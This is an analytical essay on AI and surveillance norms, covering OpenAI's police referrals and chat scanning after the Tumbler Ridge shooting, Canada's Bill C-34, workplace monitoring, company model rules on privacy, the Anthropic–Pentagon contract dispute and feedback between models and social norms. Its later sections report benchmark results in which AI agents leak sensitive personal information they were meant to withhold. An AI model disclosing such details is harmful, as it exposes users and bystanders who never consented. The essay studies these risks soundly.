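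O'Leary also wrote that OpenAI had made its criteria more flexible several months before the letter. Reviewers now allowed that a dangerous user might never mention a target, a weapon or a date. Under the new criteria, OpenAI would have referred the banned account. The company apparently began this change before the attack, so the attack cannot explain it, though the attack made it much harder to reverse.

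Altman later said he was "deeply sorry" that the company had not alerted police. British Columbia's premier called the apology "necessary, and yet grossly insufficient," according to DW (2026).

By April, OpenAI's wording had firmed from "may refer" to "we notify law enforcement" when conversations indicate an imminent and credible risk to others (*Our commitment to community safety*, 2026). According to the post, software looks for warning signs, including patterns across several conversations, and trained staff read what it flags. They can dismiss the case, ban the user or escalate the case for a deeper investigation, which happens in only a small share of cases. OpenAI also planned to let adults name a trusted contact whom it could alert if they seemed to need support.

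OpenAI made more than 200 referrals to police between July and September 2026. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, points out that OpenAI gave no baseline, so outsiders cannot tell whether referrals rose. The company also did not break the figure down. To judge the system, people would need to know how many conversations staff read to produce those referrals and how often police found a real danger. OpenAI plans to publish regular reports from early 2027.

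OpenAI announced further restrictions on October 30. ChatGPT will be able to end chats in which someone seems fixated on violence, and OpenAI may temporarily pause an account after several such chats, according to Reuters' *OpenAI To Limit Weapons Information For Teens on ChatGPT in Violence-Prevention Push* (2026). ChatGPT will also answer more cautiously when a user's recent chats contain warning signs, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026). A novelist who spends a week on a murder scene might get a more cautious answer to an unrelated question.

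When police request data, OpenAI (2025) allows disclosure only under valid legal process or in an emergency involving a danger of death or serious injury, as OpenAI (2024) did. But the company loosened its rules on disclosing data voluntarily. A warrant requirement offers little protection in those cases, because the police have not requested the data.

### Canada's response

The Canadian government soon asked an expert panel whether chatbot companies should have to report imminent threats of violence, according to The Logic. Emily Laidlaw, who studies cybersecurity law at the University of Calgary, warned that reporting every suspicion was "just not workable" (The Canadian Press' *Why forcing AI firms to report online threats may not be simple* (2026)).

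The legal scholar Michael Geist opposed the idea on privacy grounds. An earlier online harms bill, which never passed, had exempted private messages and had not required companies to search for harmful content, with a narrow exception for child abuse material. In *Why the Online Harms Act is the Wrong Way to Regulate AI*, Geist (2026) argued that a chat with an AI resembles a private message or a search query, because normally only the user and the provider see it. Extending the bill to chatbots would have brought monitoring into the kind of exchange it had exempted. Geist wanted a law requiring companies to disclose their safety policies and how they enforce them.

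Bill C-34, which the government introduced in June 2026, goes partly in that direction. Companies would have to publish their criteria, "if any," for notifying police, along with statistics on those notifications, according to Osler's *Bill C-34 at a glance* (2026). They would have no general duty to search for harmful content or report users. But if a user expresses an intention to commit suicide or seriously hurt someone, the chatbot would have to interrupt the conversation immediately and direct the user to a crisis service staffed by people.

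The bill requires a limited form of monitoring, because a chatbot must recognize a dangerous conversation to interrupt it. The model already reads each message to answer it, and it could give someone a crisis number without telling an employee or the police. Critics doubt that companies would stop there. An article in *The Epoch Times* argues that vague duties, backed by penalties of up to 3% of worldwide revenue, give companies a strong incentive to watch more closely and report more.

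British Columbia thought the bill too weak (The Canadian Press, *B.C. welcomes online safety bill, despite shortfalls, AG Niki Sharma says*, 2026). *B.C. Government Files Lawsuit Against OpenAI in California Court* (Strickland, 2026) reports that the province sued OpenAI there in September. Its attorney general also asked Ottawa to change the Criminal Code so that someone is accountable for AI. The province's independent privacy commissioner has ordered OpenAI to hand over documents about the Tumbler Ridge shooting, and the company is challenging the order (The Canadian Press, *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting*, 2026).

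Bill C-34 was still before a parliamentary committee in November, with at least 16 hours of hearings planned (Geist (2026), in *Has the Government Read Its Own Bill?*). Torys' *Bill C-34* (2026) predicts a long wait even if the bill passes, because the government must first set up a regulator and write many of the details. So far the attack has changed one company's practice more than it has changed the law.

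### Would people accept the scanning?

The case for scanning is strong. Therapists promise confidentiality, yet in many American states they may or must warn someone if a patient poses a serious threat to an identifiable person. Few people think this exception makes therapy surveillance. A user who knew the facts about Tumbler Ridge could reasonably accept a similar exception for chatbots, even if it reduced their own privacy. If so, the norm loosened through persuasion rather than erosion.

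The comparison is flawed because a therapist knows a few dozen patients, while a chatbot company scans the words of hundreds of millions of strangers. Suppose that 500 million people use a chatbot and 1,000 of them are planning an attack. A detector that caught 90% of the planners and wrongly flagged only one in 10,000 other users would flag 900 planners and about 50,000 other people. Fewer than 2% of the people flagged would be planning an attack, and to find the planners, reviewers would have to read the private conversations of everyone else flagged.

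Some of the 50,000 would be writing crime novels or venting about an ex. Others might be frightened by violent thoughts they would never act on. If they hear that ChatGPT reports people to the police, they may stop talking about those thoughts and miss a chance to be steered toward help. The Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy, a Canadian research group that supports regulating chatbots, adds that reporting works only as a last resort, once harm is close. It would prefer that companies assess risks and design safer systems earlier.

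Scanning introduced for one danger can also spread to others, as happened in the function creep of plate readers and doorbell cameras. American law has begun to require detection as well. Since November 2025, New York has required operators of companion chatbots to take reasonable steps to detect expressions of suicidal thinking, and California adopted similar requirements from January 2026, according to Davis Polk (2025). An analysis by the California Assembly describes a further bill, the PAUSE Act, that would have companion chatbots also respond to an intention to hurt other people. Legislators are making these extensions in public and giving reasons for them. Unannounced extensions are a greater worry, because a system that can recognize someone planning an attack could, with different instructions and no new installation, recognize someone planning a strike or seeking an illegal abortion.

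A limit on which dangers count would help only if someone outside OpenAI could enforce it. Bill C-34's requirement to publish criteria and statistics would at least let outsiders notice when a new category of danger is added. OpenAI currently writes the criteria and decides how much to disclose about them.

### Monitoring at work

Employees rarely choose the software on their work computers, and they can lose their jobs for refusing it. Survey estimates of how many employees are monitored vary widely, partly because the respondents and questions differ. In a survey of more than 6,000 managers in six countries, published by the OECD in 2025, 90% of American managers said their firms used at least one software tool to instruct, monitor or evaluate workers. The share averaged 79% across the four European countries and was 40% in Japan. This definition includes even simple programs for scheduling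 shifts.

Workers report less monitoring than managers do. The European Commission's research service surveyed more than 70,000 workers across the EU in 2024 and 2025, and 37% said that their employers monitored their working hours digitally. In Britain, about a third of managers told the Chartered Management Institute in 2025 that their organizations monitored employees' online activity. In a 2023 survey for the privacy regulator, only 19% of people believed that an employer had monitored them. The questions in the two British surveys differed, but some of the gap may come from people who don't know they were monitored.

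None of these figures isolates AI, which mainly changes what an employer can do with the records. A manager has no time to look through thousands of screenshots, but AI can summarize them, rank the staff and point out who seems to be looking for another job. The records can also leak. In April 2025 researchers reported that WorkComposer, a program that captures employees' screens, had left more than 21 million screenshots exposed on the internet.

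Employers that buy ChatGPT or Microsoft's Copilot for their staff gain a new kind of record, because they can generally search what employees have typed into the assistant. The commercial terms that keep these conversations out of training protect the employer's secrets from the AI company, but they don't stop the employer from reading an employee's questions about whether her rash is serious or how to report her supervisor.

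Little evidence suggests that familiarity has made AI monitoring welcome. In a 2023 Pew Research Center survey, 61% of Americans opposed employers using AI to track workers' movements, and 51% opposed using it to record what people do on their work computers. More recent answers to the same questions would be better evidence of a trend.

Objections have sometimes limited monitoring. In 2020 Microsoft launched a "productivity score" that let managers see how much named employees used email and chat, then removed the names within weeks of a public outcry. Microsoft also designed Recall so that an employer can block it but cannot turn on snapshot saving for an employee. In December 2024 France's privacy regulator fined a real estate company €40,000 for software that took regular screenshots and treated short pauses in typing as time not worked. American rules, by contrast, have loosened. In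 2025 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau withdrew guidance, less than a year old, that applied credit-reporting law to some scores that outside companies produce about workers.

### Where a ratchet is forming

| Change | Monitoring | Who decided | Could the people observed refuse? | Known reversals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recall, 2024–25 | Grew, but less than planned | Microsoft, under public pressure | Yes, it is off by default | Default changed before launch |
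| ChatGPT's memory, 2024–25 | Grew | OpenAI | Yes, but on by default for most | None |
| Screen-reading agents, 2024–25 | Grew | AI companies and the users who chose them | Users yes, their correspondents no | None |
| Anthropic's terms, 2025 | Grew | Anthropic | Yes, but the switch was set to on | None |
| Meta's use of AI chats for advertising, 2025 | Grew | Meta | In most countries, only by avoiding the AI | None |
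| Court-ordered storage of ChatGPT chats, 2025 | Grew, then shrank | A federal judge | No | Duty to save new chats ended within five months |
| OpenAI's police referrals, 2025–26 | Grew | OpenAI, later under government pressure | Only by avoiding ChatGPT | None |
| Monitoring of employees | Probably grew | Employers | Rarely | Microsoft removed names from its score |

Most of these changes increased monitoring, but a ratchet also has to be hard to reverse. Recall's default was easy to reverse because nobody yet depended on the feature and Microsoft wanted people to buy the laptops. Memory and training have not been tested in the same way. A company could shorten its retention period tomorrow, but it would give up data that its competitors still collect, and models already trained on old chats would be unaffected.

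Police referral is the closest to a ratchet because failing to report a dangerous user has much more public consequences than reporting a harmless one. When OpenAI failed to report an attacker, it faced grieving families, angry ministers and a lawsuit from a provincial government. If it wrongly reports a harmless user, police may visit his home, but the public is unlikely to hear about it. A company that responds to the errors it gets blamed for will keep lowering its threshold for reporting, even if its staff care about privacy and nobody's attitude toward surveillance has changed.

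This pressure could justify lowering the threshold for reporting users somewhat, since the June 2025 threshold may well have been too high, but it gives OpenAI no reason to stop at the right point. The company would have a reason if it included figures on mistaken referrals in its reports next year, or if people had a right to learn, once any danger had passed, that it had reported them.

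## What the rules given to AI agents are tied to

The companies that decide when to report a user also write instructions for how their models should handle information they observe. OpenAI publishes its instructions as the Model Spec, and Anthropic has a longer document that it calls a constitution. Both companies also have usage policies, which bind customers rather than the model. These documents address much that no law covers, such as what an agent may repeat after reading a colleague's email.

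Most of AI agents' rules on observation depend on current law, what people generally expect, what the user asks for, or a fixed prohibition. Even if a company never changes a rule's wording, the rule can come to permit more than it used to because what it refers to has changed. The "general public use" clause in *Kyllo* has the same weakness.

### Rules that follow expectations

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) ranks its instructions by authority. Root rules are at the top, and neither users nor the developers who build on the model can override them. System rules also come from OpenAI, which can vary them between products. Defaults rank below both, and developers or users can change them.

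The privacy rule is a root rule. The model must not answer requests for private or sensitive information about people, even if the information is somewhere online. For example, it may give out a mayor's office number but not the mayor's personal number, "given the high expectation of privacy."

This rule is among the hardest to override, yet what it requires could still change. If in ten years anyone can look up almost anyone's home address and daily movements, and hardly anybody expects otherwise, a model applying the same root rule might stop treating home addresses as private. Whether it should depends on whether an "expectation" is a prediction or a demand, an ambiguity also found in the *Katz* test. The words "even if the information is available somewhere online" suggest a demand, because they protect facts that a stranger could already find, but the rule doesn't settle the question.

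OpenAI reorganized its Model Spec around five values in October 2026. One of them, care, includes following relevant social and professional norms, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). A new section on context goes further and explicitly calls for "contextual integrity." In an example from the section, described in KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026), a woman who once told the model that she was pregnant later asks it to draft a message to her coworkers. The draft must not reveal the pregnancy. The model also shouldn't use something it remembers merely because it is available.

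A rule based on contextual integrity has the same difficulty with slow change as the theory itself. The pregnancy example is easy because most people agree about it, but it is less clear what norm applies when an agent notices from a shared calendar that a coworker has started leaving early on Thursdays.

### Rules that follow the user

OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (September 2026) described dots, always-on agents that each have their own computer and work across whatever apps the user connects. Users set goals and can write "Custom Rules" about what a dot may do, and a separate check runs before it acts. These controls protect the user fairly well, but a dot connected to an inbox also reads messages from people who never wrote any rules for it.

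Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the old and new versions. The new description of what root rules are for puts more emphasis on preventing the exposure of private information. But OpenAI moved the principle on controlling an agent's side effects from root level to user level, where the user can explicitly override it. This move may make little practical difference, given what users could already authorize, although a bystander's exposure is often this kind of side effect.

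The 2025 version also contained an exception for material that the user supplies. If someone uploads an alumni directory, the model may turn it into a spreadsheet of names, class years and phone numbers. OpenAI reasoned that the user already had the information, so reformatting it adds little risk. This reasoning is convincing for a directory but much less so for a year of recordings from camera glasses, which nobody could search by hand. As devices record more, users will have more information about other people to upload, so an exception of this kind would allow more even if the law and everyone's expectations stayed the same.

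### Prohibitions that stay put

OpenAI also has what it calls red lines, one of which is that its models should never be used to facilitate mass surveillance. Mowshowitz found these unchanged in October 2026. Its usage policies are more specific. The October 2025 version bars customers from building face recognition databases without the consent of the people in them, and from identifying people remotely in public in real time for law enforcement. It also bars them from inferring people's emotions at work or school, on much the same terms as the EU's AI Act, in effect applying a European ban to customers elsewhere. Anthropic's policy forbids tracking a person's location, emotional state or communications without consent.

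None of these rules depends on how common cameras are. The red line on "mass surveillance" is vaguer than the other rules because it does not specify how many people must be watched or whether searching existing records counts. In a city where every door has a camera, a search across all of them might come to seem routine. A ban on building a face database without consent is less likely to weaken in this way.

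The companies can also make exceptions. In 2024 Anthropic began letting selected government agencies use Claude for legally authorized foreign intelligence analysis, which its general policy would have restricted. Anthropic made the decision openly and gave its reasons, but the exception shows that the prohibition depends on the company's continued willingness to keep it.

Anthropic's instructions to the model itself don't fit neatly into the four categories. In *Claude's Constitution*, Askell and Carlsmith explain that Anthropic generally prefers good judgment to strict rules, because rules often fail to cover unforeseen situations. They also worry that training a model to follow a narrow rule can teach it something unintended about its own character. They acknowledge that clear rules are more predictable and make violations easier to identify. The version published in January 2026 therefore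 had only a short list of absolute prohibitions. The list did not name surveillance, although one item forbade helping anyone seize extreme and illegitimate power. Privacy and freedom from "undue surveillance" were instead among the many values Claude was meant to weigh.

OpenAI has moved somewhat in the same direction, arguing in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* that models need good judgment in situations their instructions don't explicitly address. When a model relies on judgment, its training largely determines how much surveillance it considers undue.

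| Rule | What fixes its content | Would it loosen as monitoring spreads? |
|---|---|---|
| Obey applicable law (OpenAI) | Legislators and courts | Yes, if the law loosens |
| Withhold private information (OpenAI) | Partly what people expect | Yes, if "expectation" means prediction |
| Respect contextual integrity (OpenAI) | Established norms | Probably, though more slowly |
| Custom Rules for dots (OpenAI) | The user | Only if users ask for more |
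| Transform what the user supplies (OpenAI, 2025) | What the user already has | Yes |
| No mass surveillance (OpenAI) | A prohibition with an undefined term | Only by reinterpretation |
| No tracking without consent (Anthropic) | A specific prohibition | No, but Anthropic can change it |
| Weigh privacy against other values (Anthropic) | Judgment learned in training | Possibly, with retraining |

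### "Any lawful use"

A dispute between Anthropic and the US Department of Defense tested whether the first kind of rule is enough. In 2025 the department gave Anthropic a contract worth up to $200 million. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth directed that the department's AI contracts permit "any lawful use." Anthropic accepted most military uses but insisted on two exceptions. According to Open Magazine's *The Claude War*, it would not allow Claude to be used to spy on Americans en masse or to kill without human involvement.

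The department replied that mass surveillance of Americans was already illegal and that it had no interest in conducting any. Officials also argued that a supplier should not be able to veto military operations, and that negotiating over each borderline case of mass surveillance would be unworkable. These objections are serious because voters can remove a government but not the management of an AI company, and an officer in a crisis can't wait for a vendor to interpret its own terms.

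Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, answered in February that, to the extent that AI surveillance of Americans was legal, this was only because the law had not caught up with the technology. Agencies can buy records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant. Each record may be harmless, but AI can cheaply combine them into a detailed picture of anyone's life.

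Amodei was right that there is a gap in the law. Even after *Chatrie*, it is unclear whether the Constitution limits the government's purchase of location data. If the law already forbade mass surveillance, as the department said, accepting Anthropic's clause would have restricted the department little, though it would have meant giving up the principle that suppliers don't set conditions. A "lawful use" term lets the department use any gaps in the law, and permits more whenever a court decides that another tool has become conventional.

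The negotiations failed on February 27. President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth said he would designate the company a supply chain risk, a label meant for suppliers through which an adversary might sabotage or spy on American systems. The designation became formal in March. A University of Oxford commentary on Claude's constitution treated the episode as evidence that AI needs effective "normative backstops."

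OpenAI announced an agreement with the department on the same day that Anthropic's talks collapsed. The agreement allowed all lawful purposes but ruled out mass domestic surveillance. Critics objected that its protections relied on existing law. Within days, OpenAI announced an amendment that barred the department from deliberately tracking or monitoring Americans, including with data it had bought. The amendment addressed the gap Amodei had described, so at least on paper the department accepted a limit more specific than "lawful." But the limit covers deliberate surveillance, which leaves room for argument about whether it protects Americans whose records turn up in a search aimed at someone else.

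Anthropic challenged the government in two courts because officials had relied on two procurement statutes with different routes for review. On August 27, Judge Rita Lin of the federal court in Northern California ruled for the company. Kelley (2026), in *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*, reports that Lin found that Anthropic's products posed no meaningful threat to national security and called the designation "unlawful retaliation." Guariglia (2026), in *Judge Rules DOD Unlawfully Retaliated Against Anthropic*, explains that the government retaliated against constitutionally protected speech.

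Lin left the department free to choose another supplier. According to *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude* (Popular AI, 2026), a customer may reject a vendor's terms and a vendor may refuse a customer's demands, but the government went too far when it ordered agencies to cut ties with Anthropic and told military contractors they could not do unrelated business with it.

Anthropic lost the other case in September, when the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the supply chain label, according to *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026). The court found "ample support" for the label, though one judge dissented. Anthropic was considering its options.

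The lawsuits concern how the government may treat a supplier, so they don't settle which kinds of AI surveillance are legal. They do show how a company can suffer for keeping a limit stricter than the law. The limit also applies only to that company's product, and a customer who dislikes it can switch to another supplier. Congress could write such a limit into law for every supplier, which would also address the department's complaint about private companies setting public rules.

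### Whether agents follow the norms

A rule against revealing a pregnancy helps only if the model obeys it. According to KIberblick, OpenAI acknowledges that its models in use "do not yet fully reflect" the Model Spec. Researchers have begun to measure the problem by giving agents ordinary errands along with information that they should not reveal.

*CI-Work* (2026) tested agents on office tasks in which information flowed in five directions, such as within a hierarchy or outside the organization. Each task typically included four pieces of information the agent needed to pass on and four sensitive ones it was supposed to withhold. There were 1,000 pieces in all, or about 125 tasks. Violation rates ranged from 15.80% for DeepSeek-R1 to 50.87% for Grok-3, and leakage rates reached 26.66%.

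Agents that conveyed more of the necessary information also tended to leak more, with a correlation of 0.40. This is a problem for developers, who need agents to be thorough, because the easiest way to make them more thorough may also make them less discreet. The agents were, however, more cautious with some recipients than with others, which *CI-Work* interprets as a rudimentary understanding of hierarchies and of the boundary between a company and outsiders.

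Memory makes it harder for models to withhold irrelevant personal details. In *CIMemories*, Niloofar Mireshghallah and colleagues (2025) gave models invented user profiles with more than 100 personal details each, then asked for help with tasks for which only some details were relevant. The worst models revealed up to 69% of the details they should have withheld. GPT-5's violation rate was 0.1% on a single task but rose to 9.6% over 40 tasks. It reached 25.1% when the researchers ran the same prompts five times, because the model leaked different details on different attempts.

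That last result matters for people who use an assistant every day. A woman who sees no mention of her divorce in one draft might reasonably conclude that the assistant is discreet, but the fortieth email could still mention it. Telling models to be careful about privacy did not solve the problem either, because they tended to overgeneralize and share too much or too little.

Newer, more capable models still make such mistakes. *AgentCIScope* (2026) gives an example involving GPT-6 Astra, one of OpenAI's recent models. A human resources employee asks the agent to send a job candidate an update using information from Gmail and Google Docs, and the agent's message breaches contextual integrity. A single example does not show how often this happens.

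Conversation between agents may cause further leaks, for example when one person's scheduling agent negotiates with another's. *Loose Lips* (2026) points out that earlier tests of multi-agent systems found new ways for information to leak but did not isolate the effect of the conversation itself. Its test extends *CIMemories* to dialogue and varies the prompt, the model family and the number of turns.

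Many of the people and documents in these experiments are invented, and researchers decide which disclosures count as wrong. *PrivacyFlow* (2026) criticizes a test called AgentDAM for counting any use of the sensitive data as a leak, no matter who receives it. Such a test measures secrecy more than contextual integrity. *PrivacyFlow* also finds no existing test that follows one agent through a series of tasks in a changing environment, which is how people use an always-on agent. The leak rates therefore don't measure the chance that a particular user's agent will reveal something on a given day.

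None of the tests shows erosion either. The norm against revealing a coworker's illness, for example, would begin to erode only if coworkers got used to such disclosures or developers stopped treating them as mistakes.

### The feedback argument

Agents that follow norms well are also a concern. Developers train models on human writing and people's ratings of model answers, so a model learns roughly what people find acceptable at the time and applies it in conversations with hundreds of millions of users. What agents routinely do becomes part of what people see as normal, and people's later judgments are used to train the next model. If people have grown a little more tolerant of monitoring out of habit, agents could spread that tolerance and make it harder to reverse.

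There is good evidence that models learn current norms. In *AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms* (2025), Strimling, Eriksson and colleagues asked GPT-4.5 to predict how appropriate Americans would find 555 everyday behaviors. It predicted the average rating more accurately than every human participant did. The leak rates show that models don't always act on the norms they know, but a model can't reproduce a norm it hasn't learned.

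There is also evidence that models can influence the people who use them. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023), Maurice Jakesch and colleagues had about 1,500 people write about whether social media was good for society. Those who used a writing assistant that favored one side wrote more in favor of that side, and their answers to a later survey also leaned toward it.

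Moshe Glickman and Tali Sharot came closest to observing a complete loop in *How Human–AI Feedback Loops Alter Human Perceptual, Emotional and Social Judgements* (2024). People judged whether groups of faces were mostly happy or sad, and chose "sad" slightly too often, about 53% of the time. An algorithm trained on their answers amplified this bias, choosing "sad" about 65% of the time. New participants who worked with the algorithm then became more likely to choose "sad" themselves.

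None of these studies was about monitoring, and judging faces in a laboratory is very different from deciding whether to film a neighbor. No experiment has shown that AI agents have changed what people think others should be allowed to observe.

The argument is also incomplete without a reason for the loop to push toward more monitoring. A model that only copied current norms would tend to preserve them, and could slow erosion. If most people in 2026 think an assistant should not report a coworker's clinic appointment to the boss, an agent trained that year would not report one for as long as it was in service, even if office customs changed.

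One reason is that the people who rate a model's answers usually judge them from the user's point of view. They can see whether the email was complete and useful, but the coworker whose appointment it mentioned doesn't rate it. The more thorough agents in *CI-Work* also leaked more, so rewarding thoroughness could also reward leaking, though *CI-Work* did not test this.

Training could also turn a gradual change of opinion into a sudden change of behavior. Suppose that 70 out of 100 raters object to mentioning the coworker's clinic appointment, and that training teaches the model to follow the majority. The agent would then withhold it almost every time, which is stricter than the raters were as a group. If only 45 object six years later, a drop of 25 percentage points, the next model might mention the appointment almost every time.

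### Holding a written rule constant

The best reply is that developers can write a rule down, keep it the same and test every new model against it, rather than leave norms to the raters. OpenAI publishes dated versions of the Model Spec and a log of changes, so outsiders can see what it has altered. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* explains that the company wants models to follow the written chain of command even when some people disagree with the result in a particular case. Its *Sharing the latest Model Spec* describes a set of prompts for testing how well models follow each principle.

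A developer can give the same thousand test cases to every model it releases and see within hours whether the answers have changed. This would be an advantage over human institutions. Nobody could test the Supreme Court of 2040 this way with a case it decided in 2001, because the justices would know the case's history.

It works best for specific prohibitions. If a rule refers to "relevant social norms," its meaning can change with those norms even if developers keep its wording for twenty years. Developers would have to keep the expected answers along with the questions, and record who gave those answers and when. People who are observed, such as coworkers and passersby, should help decide which answers are right.

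Scores also depend on which model grades the agents. *CI-Work* used GPT-5.2 both to write its test cases and to evaluate the agents' behavior. This is a practical way to check thousands of answers, but a later model may have learned looser norms. If researchers replace the grader each year, the same leak could count as a violation in 2026 and pass in 2032, and agents would appear to leak less even if their behavior hadn't changed. Researchers could detect this by running the old and new graders on the same answers.

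A company may still have good reasons to revise a rule. Askell and Carlsmith expect Claude's constitution to change in important ways and think parts of it may later look "deeply wrong." A published revision lets people compare the two versions and object. If the wording stays the same and only the model's judgment shifts, people would have to notice the change from how agents behave.
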